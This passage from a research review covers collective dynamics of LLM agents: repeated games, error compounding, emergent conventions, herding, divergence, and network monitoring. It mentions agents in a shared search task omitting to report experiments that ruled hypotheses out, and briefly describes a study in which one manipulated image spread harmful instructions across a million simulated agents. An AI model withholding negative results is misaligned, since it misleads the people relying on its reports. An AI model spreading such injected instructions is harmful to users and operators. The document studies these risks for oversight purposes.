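Some theory covers agents that learn from their context. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) considers agents that treat past play as evidence about their opponents' strategies and take future rounds into account when they respond. Under its assumptions, they eventually play a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. This still leaves many possible outcomes, because a repeated game usually has many equilibria. For example, petrol stations can be in equilibrium when each keeps its prices high for fear of retaliation.

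In experiments, agents often don't play the single-round equilibrium. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested agents in two games, one about sharing network capacity and one in which firms choose how much to produce. Agents tended to aim for the highest total payoff when their prompt covered several rounds and made clear that one side's gain was not the other's loss, though the result also depended on the model. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) examined double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both post offers, and found that prices approached the competitive level less reliably among agents than among people.

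Agents can also cycle for reasons that have little to do with learning. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), pairs of agents played ten rounds of games with two possible actions. Across four games, 91.5 per cent of the agents based on Qwen models and 83.2 per cent of those based on Granite models switched their action after every round. One game was Snowdrift, in which two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift can each shovel or wait. In 88 per cent of the Qwen pairs that alternated perfectly, both agents shovelled in the same rounds and waited in the same rounds, rather than sensibly taking turns, and so earned less than if both had always shovelled.

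The agents alternated just as persistently in Harmony, a game in which the same action is best whatever the other player does. Mutual adaptation drove the cycles in the penalty game, but it probably doesn't explain the alternation in Harmony. That alternation looks more like a general tendency of the models, so a cycle in the records does not by itself show that agents are adapting to each other.

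### Size, speed and density

Hammond and colleagues' discussion of larger, faster and denser networks is mostly about how things spread. They describe a 2024 study in which Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents and found that a single manipulated image could spread harmful instructions through the agents' ordinary exchanges. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. For example, if each affected agent passes the instructions to one new agent per step, the number affected doubles each time and passes a million after 20 steps. Making the network a thousand times larger would add only about ten steps. The faster the agents interact, the less time a person has to intervene.

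Errors can also build up without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new text, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent at the start to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.

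If each rewrite lost the same proportion of the remaining correct answers, the loss would be about 6 per cent per rewrite. Someone who tested only one rewrite would then find about 90 per cent of answers still correct and might consider the program acceptable. The rate is a poor guide to current systems because the experiment used an old model and asked it for jokes, which makes omissions more likely. A wrong answer also doesn't show whether the rewrite stated something false or only dropped a detail. Neither limitation affects how small losses compound along a chain.

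Errors spread more easily in denser networks because each agent can pass them to more others. Suppose that each wrong idea reaches d other agents and has a 20 per cent chance of taking hold in each before somebody disproves it. Each wrong idea then leads to 0.2d new ones on average, so there is a phase transition at five connections per agent, below which wrong ideas die out and above which they multiply. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) estimates the critical number of connections for four families of language models by counting how often wrong ideas led to new ones in a shared search task. Agents tended to build on components that others had already confirmed and left wrong ones untested. When they could send each other free-form messages, they often failed to report experiments that had ruled something out.

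Larger groups can also find it harder to coordinate. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents attempted a coordination task 7,150 times, and each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8 per cent. At that rate, if three agents succeeded 80 per cent of the time, fifteen would succeed about 60 per cent of the time. The effect was similar to that in human groups. But in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that size affected a group's choices non-linearly, and that the effect differed between models.

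### How a group settles on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether agents can arrive at a shared convention that nobody proposed. They used a naming game in which two agents, chosen at random from a group of 24, each picked a letter from a list of ten. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group.

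Every group still settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, groups did so by round 15, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Any letter would have served equally well, but groups settled on some much more often than others. This happened even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, whose agents showed no significant preference among the ten letters before their first interaction.

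To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and measured how often an agent based on Llama 3.1 chose each letter after each possible history. It chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in its first interaction and 48.7 per cent in its second, neither significantly different from half. In its third, it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time.

The bias came mainly from how the agent responded to failure. After one match it nearly always kept its letter, and after one mismatch it nearly always switched. But an agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Agents therefore met M slightly more often in later rounds, which produced more matches on M and more agents that kept it. This feedback turned a small difference, which no agent showed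 at the start, into a strong tendency of the whole group.

Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly a settled group keeps to its letter by adding agents that always played the other one. They looked for the smallest share of these agents that would convert the rest. In experiments with people, researchers have found a threshold of about 25 per cent. With language models, it ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. Ashery and colleagues gave most of the models only 30 rounds to change, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

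### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

The naming game rewards agents for agreeing, but agents also follow each other when they have no incentive to. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets. In the new version, each agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

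For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose songs without any information about the other agents. Another 16 groups of 720 agents could see how many recommendations each song already had in their own group, and in eight of those groups the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list. All groups started with no recommendations, so any large difference between groups of the same kind had to come from early choices.

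Without the counts, two random halves of the agents gave the songs nearly the same shares of recommendations. With the counts, the groups' choices diverged from one another and shifted away from those of the independent agents. On one standard measure, the average shift was about nine times as large as in the human experiment when agents saw only the counts, and four times as large when the list was also sorted. This is path dependence, as in Pólya's urn. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents in the sorted groups predicted the later shares better than the songs' independent appeal did.

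In 15 of the 16 human groups, the ranking partly corrected itself, moving closer to the independent ranking in the second half than it had been in the first. Among the agents in sorted groups, the average change was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues caution that their agents read lyrics while people had listened to music, and that only a matched experiment with people could separate the effects of these differences. They also note that correction might come later in a longer run. The comparison between models is safer because they all did the same task. More capable models herded less, especially with sorted lists. In that condition, GPT-5 was close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far from its independent choices.

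### How fast do identical groups drift apart?

Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had seen chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) is the most direct test since then. Five agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds, stated their preferences among three options after each round, and then made a joint decision.

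In one version, Shimao and colleagues ran the committee on a small, 7-billion-parameter model on a single computer and removed all randomness, so exact repeats gave identical transcripts. They then changed the wording or layout of the question without changing its meaning. Across 20 such variants of each of 12 questions, the committees' preferences generally moved further apart as the discussion continued, and the final decision often changed. When the agents answered once without discussion, decisions were often less sensitive to the wording, though not for every question. Discussion therefore seems to amplify the initial differences caused by wording.

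The second version used commercial models over the internet, where even repeated runs with the same wording differ slightly. Shimao and colleagues measured how quickly the average distance between runs grew from round 3 to round 20. For one question about health policy, their growth rates correspond to these figures:

| Committee | Growth per round | Growth over 17 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no assigned roles | 2.2% | 1.5-fold |
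| One model, assigned roles | 5.6% | 2.5-fold |
| Several models, no assigned roles | 9.9% | 5.0-fold |
| Several models, assigned roles | 5.3% | 2.4-fold |

Mixing models and assigning roles each increased the divergence, but doing both produced less divergence than mixing alone. For comparison, the gap between the two chaotic cities in the road example grew about 1.5-fold a day. The committees' divergence took 17 rounds to grow that much in the first row and about four in the third. Growth this small over so few rounds could be either exponential separation or steady drift, and random variation in the commercial services could by itself produce some of the drift. Shimao and colleagues don't claim to have proved chaos. Hammond and colleagues' statement therefore still stands, although it is now clear that an exactly repeatable committee can be very sensitive to wording.

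Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, looked for where such differences begin. A model gives every possible next token a score, and sometimes the top two are almost tied. They slightly changed the model's internal numbers at selected tokens and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens. It changed in 11.8 per cent of 5,120 trials at near-ties and in none of 2,560 trials where one token scored clearly highest. They followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion. All 15 transcripts stayed different, but only three committees reached a different decision.

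*Chaos in reason* (2026), which studies single models reasoning step by step, finds that a small difference between two runs can stay hidden, or even shrink, while both choose the same tokens. Once one token differs, the runs separate suddenly, whereas a small gap in the traffic model usually grows a little every day. These sudden separations prevent a reliable estimate of the Lyapunov exponent.

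A single agent can also diverge from one run to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of single agents on programming tasks at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model should always choose the most likely token. Two runs of one agent were identical for 93 tokens and then diverged. The likely cause is rounding, which *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) examines as a source of unpredictable output. Researchers who find divergence in a group therefore need to compare it with that of a single agent before attributing it to interaction.

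### A forum for agents

The largest set of records from outside the laboratory comes from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from the site's first eight months, written by about 185,000 active agents, and found many of the statistical patterns of human forums. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and reported that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities.

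*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), by contrast, suggests that much of the activity may resemble conversation without sustained exchange. Agents that learned to write from human forums could reproduce the patterns of those forums without influencing each other much. People can also write an agent's prompt, and some may have written posts themselves. Unlike the song experiment, Moltbook has no parallel copy in which the agents couldn't see each other, so researchers can't tell from its records how much of the behaviour comes from feedback.

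Groups of agents were still fairly rare in early 2025, according to Hammond and colleagues, but some already traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to military commanders.

### What a test of one agent can miss

Testing an agent with an empty memory would have missed the preference for M, which appeared only in the third interaction. But Ashery and colleagues traced that preference by giving single agents particular histories, so detecting it doesn't always require a group. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) found something similar in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation* when they linked two copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so that one read the other's messages. One category of output rose from about 4 per cent of the reader's rounds to about 25 per cent, although the sender almost never produced it. Recorded messages from a third copy had about the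 same effect, so the behaviour required incoming text but not a live partner.

It is hard to know which text to use when testing an agent alone. A tester can show one agent a list in which some song has 50 recommendations, but must run the whole group to learn which songs will get that many and how often. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) concludes that authorities can't audit pricing agents by examining only their prompts and underlying models. It found that prices depended on how sellers deployed their agents and which competitors they faced. One setup, which showed the agent its rivals' past prices and asked for a single price, made high prices easy to maintain.

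### Simulating the group

Simulation can reveal tendencies even when individual runs are unpredictable. *Emergence World* (2026) placed ten agents in each of five identical simulated worlds for 15 days. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Exact figures varied between repeated runs, but the broad behaviour of each world was consistent. A developer could therefore learn a system's general tendencies from a few runs, provided that the simulation resembles the real setting.

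Large simulations of the strongest models are expensive, so Hammond and colleagues suggest training smaller models to stand in for them. That training would matter because, in Hashemi and colleagues' results, Gemma 3 4B herded so much more than GPT-5 that using it as a substitute without such training would greatly exaggerate the danger. In the naming game, even successive versions of Llama differed in which conventions they could sustain, so a simulation may also need to be repeated after every model update.

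Simulations can also test remedies. Shimao and colleagues reduced the number of earlier arguments that each committee member could see from 15 to 3, and divergence slowed for all four questions they tried. Forgetting also helped in the traffic model, where it replaced chaos with a two-day cycle. Adjusting the temperature is less reliable. Hashemi and colleagues lowered it for the non-reasoning models, but this did not reduce herding overall. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studies groups whose conversations lose variety without the retraining involved in model collapse. It reports no simple effect on variety across five temperatures, and less coherent text at the highest.

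### Watching the whole network

Once agents are in use, Hammond and colleagues propose monitoring the network as well as its members. An observer could record how often agents deal with each other and with people, whether clusters form, and which agents have become central. The song experiment suggests that early records would be especially useful, since the first 30 of 720 choices were so predictive of the outcome. An operator might keep an accidental early lead from deciding the outcome by hiding the counts until more agents had chosen independently, though Hashemi and colleagues did not test this.

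Monitoring is harder when the agents belong to different firms, because no single firm sees the whole network. An observer may also need to read the messages, because in the rewriting experiment a count of messages would have looked normal while the facts disappeared.

Hammond and colleagues also suggest that regulators might require developers of the most important systems to stagger updates or limit their size and frequency. In the two-road model, staggering restored stability because fewer drivers changed routes at once. The case for staggering updates to language-model agents still rests mainly on such models. A staggered release would at least leave time to compare agents with and without the new version, and to reverse the update if something went wrong.

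But even a gradual release could cause a sudden change. If the new version favours a different convention, the first agents to run it could act like the committed minority in the naming game. They would probably keep to that convention less consistently, since they too would adapt to their partners. Still, in a group that tips at 2 per cent, a trial release to 5 per cent of the agents might be enough to switch the rest to the new convention.
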